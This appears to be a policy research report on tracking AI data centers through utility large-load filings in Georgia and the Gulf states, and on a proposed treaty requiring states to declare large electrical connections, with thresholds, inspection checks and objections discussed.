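A vertically integrated utility has little need for a public connection queue, because one company receives the request, plans the power plant and builds the line, and its staff can settle the details among themselves. In Texas, by contrast, a request passes between the customer, a transmission company and ERCOT, and projects compete for capacity on lines that many companies share. Outsiders learn of requests to an integrated utility only if someone with authority over it requires it to publish them.

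Where a single utility runs the grid, its plans for large customers usually become public through a regulator. Louisiana's commission made Entergy's plans for Meta public because it had to approve particular power plants. Georgia's commission goes further and asks for a regular report on every large project. In the Gulf, the state owns the main power companies and often has a stake in the customer too, so most of the public evidence comes from announcements, bank loans and foreign partners.

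### Georgia Power's quarterly reports

Georgia Power owns power plants and supplies 2.8 million customers. To settle a case about the October 2023 update to its long-term plan, it agreed to send the Georgia Public Service Commission a report on large loads every quarter. Its *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) lists 113 projects, 101 of them in a category called "Data Center/Crypto". Each entry includes the project's exact size in megawatts, its stage, the quarter when service should start and the expected demand in every year to 2037. Georgia Power blacked out the names, cities, counties and coordinates.

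Georgia Power's reports come out quickly. The 13 entries added in the first quarter of 2026 are dated January 22 to March 31, and the company filed the report on May 15, so outsiders could read about them 6 to 16 weeks later. The largest is a 3,500 MW data center that is expected to start drawing power in 2031. ERCOT publishes nothing comparable about individual projects.

An exact size can also help identify a project. The report lists a 3,210 MW data center that was still under technical review and due to start in the second quarter of 2028. The cover letter blacks out the commitments that Georgia Power added in April, but a footnote in the report gives them as 3,200 MW. Georgia Power (2026) had already announced in April that its commitments had risen from 12,400 MW and 31 customers at the end of March to 15,600 MW and 32 customers, so one new customer accounted for the increase.

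Georgia Power's *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026), dated August 27, covers a 3,210 MW contract that the company filed as a trade secret "in its entirety". The customer was almost certainly OpenAI, because a day earlier Georgia Power (2026) had announced approval of its 3,200 MW contract with OpenAI in Effingham County. CBS News' *Georgia Power gets clearance to serve OpenAI's massive AI data center* gives a schedule of 2028 to 2032 for the site, which OpenAI calls Project Camellia. At 1.8 kW per chip, the site could run almost 1.8 million H100s.

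The project was already in the previous quarterly report, from February 2026, at 3,255 MW. Readers therefore had more than two years' warning of a very large data center, but could not tell where in Georgia it would be. That report also listed a second project of the same size, which had shrunk to 1,400 MW by May. Because 3,255 MW is an unusual figure, the two entries may have been alternative sites for one developer, in which case the February total counted the same demand twice.

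### What Georgia Power forecast and what appeared

The table below from Kadoa's *US Datacenter Tracker*, compiled from the company's filings, shows how differently requests and construction moved. The last column includes projects already running.

| Quarter | Large-load pipeline | Committed | Construction begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 19.6 GW | 6.2 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Q3 2024 | 34.6 GW | 8.0 GW | 3.7 GW |
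| Q2 2025 | 56.8 GW | 8.8 GW | 3.7 GW |
| Q3 2025 | 50.9 GW | 11.0 GW | 7.3 GW |
| Q1 2026 | 73.1 GW | 12.4 GW | 8.5 GW |

Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, the pipeline grew by 22 GW and no further project broke ground. Utility Dive reported that the pipeline shrank in the next quarter because 14.3 GW of projects left it, while the amount under construction nearly doubled. The last column is a much better guide for finding real sites.

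Georgia Power does not expect all the load in its pipeline to materialize. Its Load Realization Model estimates the chance that a customer will choose Georgia, choose Georgia Power as its supplier and finish the project. The model also assumes that most customers will use less power than they announce, and that experienced cloud companies will come closer to the full amount than developers without a tenant.

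The forecasts were still too high. In *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, written for the commission's staff, Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025) compared four forecasts of large load in 2025 with the load running on July 31 of that year. Georgia Power's 2023 forecast was 454% too high, or about five and a half times the actual load. The next two were 126% and 84% too high, and the one from August 2025 was 16% too high.

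The public copy of the testimony redacts the underlying megawatts and percentages, but it gives the gap, in percentage points, between the share of announced load that Georgia Power expected to materialize and the share that did. That gap and the size of the error are enough to calculate both shares. For the 2023 forecast, the expected share was 5.54 times the actual share and 29 percentage points higher, so the actual share was 29 ÷ 4.54, or about 6%.

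| Forecast | Too high by | Share of announced load expected | Share that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 454% | 35% | 6% |
| Budget 2025 | 126% | 25% | 11% |
| February 2025 | 84% | 28% | 15% |
| August 2025 | 16% | 22% | 19% |

The last row is approximate because the published figures are rounded. The share that appeared rises from row to row, probably because customers kept reducing the load they planned to use in 2025. Some of the missing load may also have been due after July.

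Trokey and colleagues blame most of the shortfall on data centers that had opened but drew less power than planned. An inspector who estimated a new site's chip count from its announced megawatts would therefore overestimate the computing there, at least in the early years.

Of 135 data-center projects that entered the pipeline after the 2023 forecast, 33, totaling 11.3 GW, had left it. Three of them left because they had shrunk below the 115 MW reporting threshold for data centers. They may still be built, so a project's disappearance from the list does not prove that it was canceled. A 114 MW site could run about 63,000 H100s and would never appear on the list.

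The commission can change what outsiders see. Under its rules for customers of 100 MW or more, the staff reviews each contract, and the OpenAI contract went ahead without a public vote when the staff did not object. In return, the staff and the company agreed on a new public report twice a year on how the data centers are performing and a public summary of each new contract (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2026). Critics thought more work remained (Kann and Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*). The commission will soon have a Democratic majority (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*), and it could use the same authority to demand names and counties.

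### Abu Dhabi's planning statements

In Abu Dhabi, the state-owned Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) buys the electricity that power plants produce. TAQA, which the state also controls, owns plants and the transmission network. A large campus would normally get its power through these two companies. It could instead generate its own power under a "self-supply" license, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

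EWEC publishes a summary of its Statement of Future Capacity Requirements every year. In the edition for 2024 to 2037, EWEC wanted 2.6 GW of quick-starting gas turbines by 2027 and 2.5 GW of more efficient gas plants by 2028, within a total of 9.3 GW of gas capacity by 2030. The edition gives much less detail about who needs the power. MEED's *Abu Dhabi to quit gas-fired generation by 2050* describes a model built on clean-energy targets and macroeconomic data. Such a model would probably include a data center only as part of total demand.

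Officials speak about AI in similarly general terms. In August 2026, an Abu Dhabi official attributed more than 300 billion dirhams (about $82 billion) of planned investment to population growth, economic expansion and AI, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026).

A large enough campus would show up in the total anyway. MEES, an energy newsletter, reported an earlier EWEC forecast that the emirate's peak demand would rise from 16.4 GW to 21.6 GW by 2029. A 5 GW campus would add almost as much as that increase, so a reader comparing successive forecasts could notice it, but a 200 MW site would be too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions.

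### The Abu Dhabi AI campus

The US and UAE presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the campus a planned size of 5 GW, with a first phase of 1 GW, and describes the campus as the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the consortium. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

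At full size and running constantly, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's total demand of 173 TWh. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) also estimates a quarter of current demand, and describes a supply that combines gas, nuclear power and solar power with batteries.

The most information about the gas came from a power plant's financing. On December 30, 2025, TAQA and EWEC completed financing for Al Dhafra, a 1 GW plant that will cost 3.6 billion dirhams (about $980 million). Khaleej Times' *Taqa, EWEC announce financial closing for 1GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* (2025) reports that the plant will supply data-center projects and that local and international banks, including Standard Chartered, are lending about 85% of the money. TAQA's transmission company will build lines from the new capacity to "new sources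 of energy demand", according to Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing*. The plant's capacity matches the first phase of the campus, but neither article names Stargate as the customer.

Official documents did not give the location. In April 2026, during the war that began that February, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site and threatened to attack it. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed that the campus was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The power plant's name would have been a weak clue, because Al Dhafra is also a region that covers most of the emirate.

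| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| 5 GW in total, 1 GW in the first phase | Government announcement, May 2025 |
| 1 GW gas plant for data centers, with new lines | Financing announcement, December 2025 |
| Site near Al Dhafra Air Base | Iranian video, April 2026, confirmed by unnamed people |
| First 200 MW due in 2026 | Press report, September 2026 |
| Later phases probably spread across the UAE | Unnamed people, September 2026 |

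None of these facts came from tenders or satellite images. Images could fill the biggest gap in what is known by showing how much of the first phase has been built. Construction began in 2025, and G42 told Reuters in September 2026 that work was progressing as planned, but Zanon still found progress unclear in late October. The original site covers 26 square kilometers, or about 260,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, so anyone who knew the rough location could follow the construction of its large buildings.

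The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects all data centers in the UAE to use a little over 6 TWh in 2030, up from about 3 TWh in 2025, Chambers reports. Stargate's first phase alone would use almost 9 TWh a year if it ran constantly at 1 GW. Either Wood Mackenzie expects much of that phase to open late or run well below capacity, or its forecast is too low.

The war has also given the UAE a reason to hide its data centers. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the country and one in Bahrain. Officials are considering several smaller campuses in place of one, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. If eight sites shared the 4 GW that remains after the first phase, each would still draw 500 MW, fifty times the size at which satellite searches become reliable. A data hall inside a mountain would be harder to find by satellite, but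 it would still need power lines and a way to get rid of its heat.

### Saudi Arabia and Oman

Saudi Arabia has a similar structure. The state-controlled Saudi Electricity Company runs the grid, and a state buyer, the Saudi Power Procurement Company, holds tenders for new power plants. Bidders need to know a plant's size, fuel and location, so a tender can reveal where generation will grow. But the buyer pools the electricity for the whole country and has no reason to tell bidders who will use it.

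The clearest figure for AI comes from a company plan. Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, intends to build about 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030, according to Chambers. That could power roughly a million H100s, but a plan like this gives an inspector no addresses or dates for individual sites.

Oman's system is small enough for its totals to be more revealing. The *7-Year Statement*, an annual demand outlook from the state power buyer, Oman PWP, has separate forecasts for the main grid and the southern system, Dhofar. Peak demand in Dhofar is forecast to rise from 801 MW in 2024 to 1,469 MW in 2031, according to the Oman Observer. A single 300 MW data center would account for 45% of that growth, so including it would almost certainly change the forecast visibly. It would account for only about 6% of the growth expected on the main grid, where the outlook attributes rising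 demand to the economy and to unspecified "large-scale projects".

### Which outside sources would survive secrecy

Lenders would be the easiest source of information for a rich state to remove. Banks ask what a plant is for and who will pay for its power, and the answers often appear in publicity about the loan. Abu Dhabi could pay for a $980 million plant from its own funds, leaving no bank with a record of it.

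Foreign companies are harder for a state to silence because they report to investors elsewhere. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it was building a 200 MW data center in the UAE, according to The National's *AI growth to drive 500% surge in data centre power demand* (2026). But Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond when Reuters asked about the changes to the Abu Dhabi campus. A state could also choose contractors from a country with weaker disclosure rules, or use only domestic ones.

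When two governments sign an agreement, both have a copy. The UAE got access to Nvidia chips after agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers, so the US government has both a reason and some leverage to ask where the chips are. But such an agreement covers only the sites that both sides already know about, because a state would leave out a secret one.

If a Gulf state tried to hide a data center, chip export licenses would probably remain useful longest, because the US government holds the files. US exporters generally need a license to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf, and the application identifies the buyer and the destination. The US government normally keeps these files confidential, so an inspector could use them only if Washington cooperated. They also would not cover smuggled chips or chips made elsewhere.

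The hardest site to find would be a modest one that uses chips diverted from a declared campus. A hidden 200 MW data center would add about 1% to the UAE's electricity demand, less than the weather can change it from one year to the next. The state could pay for it without banks and build it without foreign partners. If filled with GB200s, it would have the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. An inspector could still count the chips at the declared campus and compare the total with the number sent there under export licenses.

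## Declaring large electrical connections under an AI treaty

Georgia's quarterly reports, Brazil's portal and China's environmental files all exist for domestic reasons, and a government that wanted to hide a data center could stop publishing them. A treaty could require each state to report its large electrical connections to the other members or to an inspection agency. This idea is mostly undeveloped. Published proposals for AI agreements discuss electricity mainly as something for other states to monitor, and their proposed declarations cover chips, computing or data centers.

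### What existing proposals ask for

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without the consent of the state it suspects. An intelligence service would get grid data by espionage, or measure activity on the grid with its own devices, and estimate a building's computing from the electricity it receives. The suspected state would not have to report anything about its grid. Wasil and colleagues expect such estimates to catch only large violations, and note that a state could hide a data center's demand by putting the data center inside a power plant.

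*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, has a similar entry on power-grid analysis, which adds surveillance of off-grid generation. They also come closest to proposing a declaration. They suggest a registry that might cover every data center drawing more than 1 MW, including those without AI chips, because an owner could convert them later. Elsewhere they consider making states report every data center above 5 MW, but they prefer to track chips.

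In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose putting power meters inside known AI data centers to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing there. To find hidden sites, they would rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

The most complete treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, giving its location, chip types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The treaty would use power monitoring only to find clusters that a state left out. Scher and colleagues rate such monitoring "very useful" to foreign inspectors looking for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents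 or more, and give it no rating for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. They also sketch earlier stages. In one, the United States and China would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centers every year.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these four. Five, among them *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Harack, Trager and colleagues, include power monitoring, which Koopmanschap and Barten classify as a way to detect hidden computing. Seven include a registry of chip locations. The comparison has no category for a register of electrical connections.

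Such a register would list a 200 MW customer whether it was a smelter or an AI cluster, so the state could not leave out an AI cluster by calling it a warehouse. A list of data centers, by contrast, would depend on the state admitting what each building is.

### The nuclear precedent

The closest precedent is nuclear inspections. Most countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For decades its inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a second agreement that widens what a state has to declare.

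A state that accepts the Protocol describes every building on its nuclear sites, including those without nuclear material. It reports uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and the manufacture of specialized equipment, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges. It also gives its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and the state updates most of it once a year.

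Inspectors can compare the declaration with other evidence. IAEA analysts read scientific papers, trade data and news reports, and they routinely use satellite images to evaluate states' reports and plan inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note. Member states also share intelligence, as they did about Iran's undeclared enrichment. If an image shows a building that is missing from a site map, the IAEA can ask for an explanation and then visit, usually with 24 hours' notice.

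A secret AI program would probably need a substation, much as a secret nuclear program would probably need a factory that makes centrifuge parts, even though the substation holds no chips and the factory holds no uranium. But far more industries need 100 MW of electricity than need centrifuge parts, so declarations of electrical connections would include many more innocent entries than declarations of centrifuge-part factories.

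### What a declaration could contain

No published draft of such a declaration appears to exist, so these terms are only an illustration. Each state would list every site that can draw 10 MW or more, from the grid or from its own generators. To make it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a site into smaller connections, the state would add up neighboring connections, as New York's grid operator has proposed to do within two miles.

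| Field | What the state reports | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Coordinates of the substation and the customer's buildings | Satellite images |
| Megawatts | Agreed maximum, planned later stages, last year's highest demand | Transformers, cooling equipment, meters |
| Customer | Legal name, parent company, main user of any computers | Company registers, equipment orders |
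| Dates | Application, signed agreement, expected and actual energization | Construction progress |
| Purpose | AI, other computing, cryptocurrency mining, industry or other | Visits, pattern of power use |
| On-site power | Type, capacity and start date of generators | Air permits, gas pipelines |

Planned connections matter most for early warning, and the treaty would have to define when a plan becomes reportable. If states reported every application in full, speculative requests would swamp the list, since Texas alone had 474 GW of requests in June 2026. If they reported only projects with an engineering plan, the warning would come later. At New Carlisle, it would have shrunk from 20 months to 13.

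A two-step rule would be a reasonable compromise. The state would send a short notice giving the location, size and applicant within 30 days of an application, and complete the entry when the customer signed. It would also report withdrawals, so that inspectors could notice when several small requests replaced a large one.

Yearly updates, as in the nuclear Protocol, would be too slow, because xAI needed only about four months from starting site work in Memphis to its first computing. The 90-day cycle that Scher and colleagues propose for chips would suit connections better, but most of a project as fast as xAI's could still fit between two updates. States could therefore report new on-site generation separately, perhaps 60 days before it starts.

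Governments would collect information about large connections from utilities. This would be much easier in China than in the United States, though PJM's proposed registry would already cover the largest customers in its region.

The inspection agency could send the state a written question about any entry on the list or any place missing from it, and the state would have 30 days to answer. If the answer did not settle the matter, inspectors could visit the substation, read the meter and see where the cables lead. They would ask to enter the data hall only if doubts remained.

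Scher and colleagues would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. But an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block inspections of its own sites. Inspectors could also make at most 20 such visits a year in one country. A routine right to visit substations, which reveal much less than data halls, would let inspectors begin without the Council's consent.

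### Where to set the threshold

Scher and colleagues would regulate clusters much smaller than any grid record could show. Their limit is 16 H100s, which need about 21 kW for the servers alone, or 29 kW at 1.8 kW per chip. By ERCOT's figures, about seven Texas homes use 29 kW at peak hours. They chose this limit partly because 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, the most their draft allows for training a model.

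The table extends their calculation to sites just below several possible thresholds, using their assumptions about chip efficiency. The counts are the 2023 estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

| Threshold | H100s just below it | Time to reach the training limit | Data centers at or above it worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | 42,000 | 7 hours | No estimate |
| 10 MW | 5,600 | 2 days | 335 to 1,325 |
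| 1 MW | 560 | 3 weeks | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 0.1 MW | 56 | 7 months | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 29 kW | 16 | 2 years | No estimate |

At 10 MW, the list would also include many factories. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers probably misses many company-owned and Chinese ones, and developers have built more since 2023. An inspection agency could probably still manage such a list, because the IAEA already monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. At 1 MW, data centers alone could number in the tens of thousands.

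However, a site just under 10 MW could exceed the draft's training limit in about two days, so a connection threshold could not enforce a chip limit of 16 H100s. It could only help find the largest clusters, and chip registers would have to cover the rest.

Inspectors could also independently check a list of connections of 10 MW or more, because satellite searches become reliable at about that size. For smaller connections, they would mostly have to trust the state. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests similarly left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

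A fixed threshold would quickly become less useful. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to fall from 10 MW to about 1 MW in five years to cover the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. To keep up with both trends, the threshold would have to fall to about 2 MW after one year and 0.1 MW after three. Their draft would ban research into more efficient algorithms and AI chips, partly because such research makes violations easier to hide.

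### Checking the list

Inspectors would start by comparing the state's declared list with data centers found in satellite images. Suppose a state declares 300 data centers, and an independent search of images finds 250, of which 244 are on the list. The inspectors would ask about the other six, some of which may be smaller than they look or may not have power yet.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many sites both sources missed. The state declared 244 of the 250 sites that the search found (97.6%). If it declared the same share of all its data centers, the country has about 300 ÷ 0.976 = 307. Seven would then be undeclared, including one that the images also missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

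The method assumes that a site missing from the list is no less likely to appear in satellite images than a listed one. That is reasonable when the omission is careless, but a state that leaves a site off the list on purpose will also try to hide it from satellites. The true number of undeclared sites could then be higher than the estimate.

Chip deliveries provide a separate check. If a state declares 900 MW of AI sites, those sites can run about 500,000 H100s. If suppliers have delivered 700,000, the other 200,000 would need another 360 MW to run. They might be in storage, or in a building that the state declared as something else, and inspectors could ask to see them. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar check using customs data. A surge of chip imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need would count as evidence of a violation. Transformer orders are less informative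 because every heavy industry buys transformers.

Inspectors can make the same comparison at a single site, a method Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. A site that declares 50,000 H100s should draw about 90 MW. If its meter shows 130 MW, the extra 40 MW could be running another 22,000 chips. Older chips or ordinary servers in the same building would make the result less certain.

Meter data could also reveal an undeclared customer. If a substation receives 400 MW on average, but its declared customers and the local network use 340 MW, the 60 MW difference is far too large to be explained by electrical losses.

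Published records can confirm details that images don't show. Huawei's environmental file in Guizhou lists three transformers at first and eight eventually, so a declaration that gave only the first stage would be incomplete. Inspectors should ask for an explanation when a permit has no matching declaration, but a declaration with no published permit is normal in countries that publish little.

A site's purpose is the easiest part of a declaration to falsify. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to check it with a power meter. When a cluster trains a model, its chips usually work in step, so the site's power demand rises and falls in a rhythm. The paper's program detects this rhythm and follows it as it drifts. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of training runs at sites declared as only running finished models, with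 a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, much faster than ordinary billing meters, so inspectors would need their own.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step evaded the program, hiding up to 73% of five-minute samples. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. These results need confirmation at a working data center, where other equipment and changing workloads could obscure the rhythm.

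### Objections

**Most large loads are not AI.** Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data centers' electricity went to other computing. They argue that inspectors would end up asking about chips anyway, so it is simpler to track the chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories. This is a good reason not to rely on connections alone, but chip tracking also has gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, and any of those that are running need electricity.

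Listing ordinary customers also helps inspectors, because a state might disguise a cluster as one of them. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a secret data center, and inspectors could find the smelters in a connection register. They could check most other entries from an image alone. Scher and Thiergart conclude that agreements would probably benefit from monitoring both data centers and chips.

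**Grid maps are sensitive.** A list of a country's largest electricity users would be valuable to saboteurs or an enemy air force, and Iran has already threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. Some data centers also run governments' classified networks. But the declaration would not need a diagram of the grid, and most 10 MW substations are visible from space. States have exchanged more dangerous information before. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union had a classified agreement to share the coordinates and site diagrams of their weapons.

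A state worried about disclosing its large connections could file a sealed list, with one encrypted entry for each square of a map, including the empty squares. If inspectors found a suspicious building, the state would unlock the entry for that square, and a digital fingerprint filed with the original list would prove that nobody had changed it. But inspectors could not add up the megawatts in the sealed entries and compare the total with chip deliveries.

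Exempting military sites would be riskier. The EU leaves data centers that serve only defense out of its reporting rules, which makes sense for energy statistics. In an AI treaty, the same exemption would let a cheating state avoid declaring its cluster by putting it at a military site. States could instead declare each military site's location and megawatts and describe its purpose only as "military".

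A duty to declare large grid connections would miss off-grid sites unless it covered any site that can use 10 MW, whatever the power source. Even then, no utility would have records that could contradict an off-grid site's false declaration. Inspectors would depend on images, fuel deliveries and turbine orders, and a nuclear reactor would remove most of the fuel evidence. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds.

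A data center inside a power plant's fence is easier to deal with, because the state would report how much electricity each large plant produces and how much it sends to the grid. If a plant produced 1,000 MW and delivered 700 MW, its own pumps and fans would use only part of the missing 300 MW.

### What an omission would prove

A state that wanted a secret cluster would leave it off the list, so the declaration alone would not reveal the site. But if inspectors found the site some other way, its omission from the list would affect what they could conclude.

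Without a duty to declare large connections, an unlisted 100 MW building is weak evidence of a violation. ERCOT, Britain's grid operator and China's grid companies do not publish most customers' records, so missing records are normal. With that duty, failing to list the building would itself be a violation. Inspectors would only have to show that the site could draw more than 10 MW and that the state had not listed it. They would not have to prove that it was training a model, or even that it contained chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the related point that a treaty can define refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation, even if nobody ever sees what the state was hiding.

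Iran's enrichment plants show why the deadline for declaring a facility matters. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building one at Natanz. Under the rule that applied to Iran then, a state had to give the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz in secret did not in itself break the rule. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, which required notice as soon as a state decided to build. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about a second plant, at Fordow, days before American, British and French leaders announced that they knew of it. This time the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to report the plant as required. Iran answered that it had gone back to the old rule in 2007, but the IAEA held that Iran could not do so on its own.

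A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a duty to declare could strengthen the evidence. Suppose inspectors find a large building with heavy electrical equipment, and one such building in 100 is a secret AI site. Suppose also that secret sites never appear in any record and that the state can never explain them convincingly.

| What inspectors know | Share of ordinary sites in the same position | Chance that the site is secret |
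|---|---|---|
| No public record, no duty to declare | 60% | 1.7% |
| Missing from a mandatory list | 2% | 34% |
| Missing, and the state cannot explain why | 0.1% | 91% |

The improvement depends on utilities reporting ordinary sites carefully. If they forgot 20% of those sites, a missing entry would raise the chance to only about 5%. A treaty could therefore let states correct their lists without penalty for the first year or so, while utilities learned what to report.

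Even at 91%, inspectors would not know what was in the building, which could be a weapons laboratory or another secret government facility. But they would have a strong case for a visit, and the state would have to explain a violation that its rivals could describe in one sentence.

A careful state might decide it was safer to declare the site as an aluminum smelter, but it would then have to maintain a claim that inspectors could check. A smelter has very long halls, receives regular deliveries of alumina, and doesn't need rows of chillers. If satellite images later showed chillers on the roof, the state would have to explain them or change its declaration.
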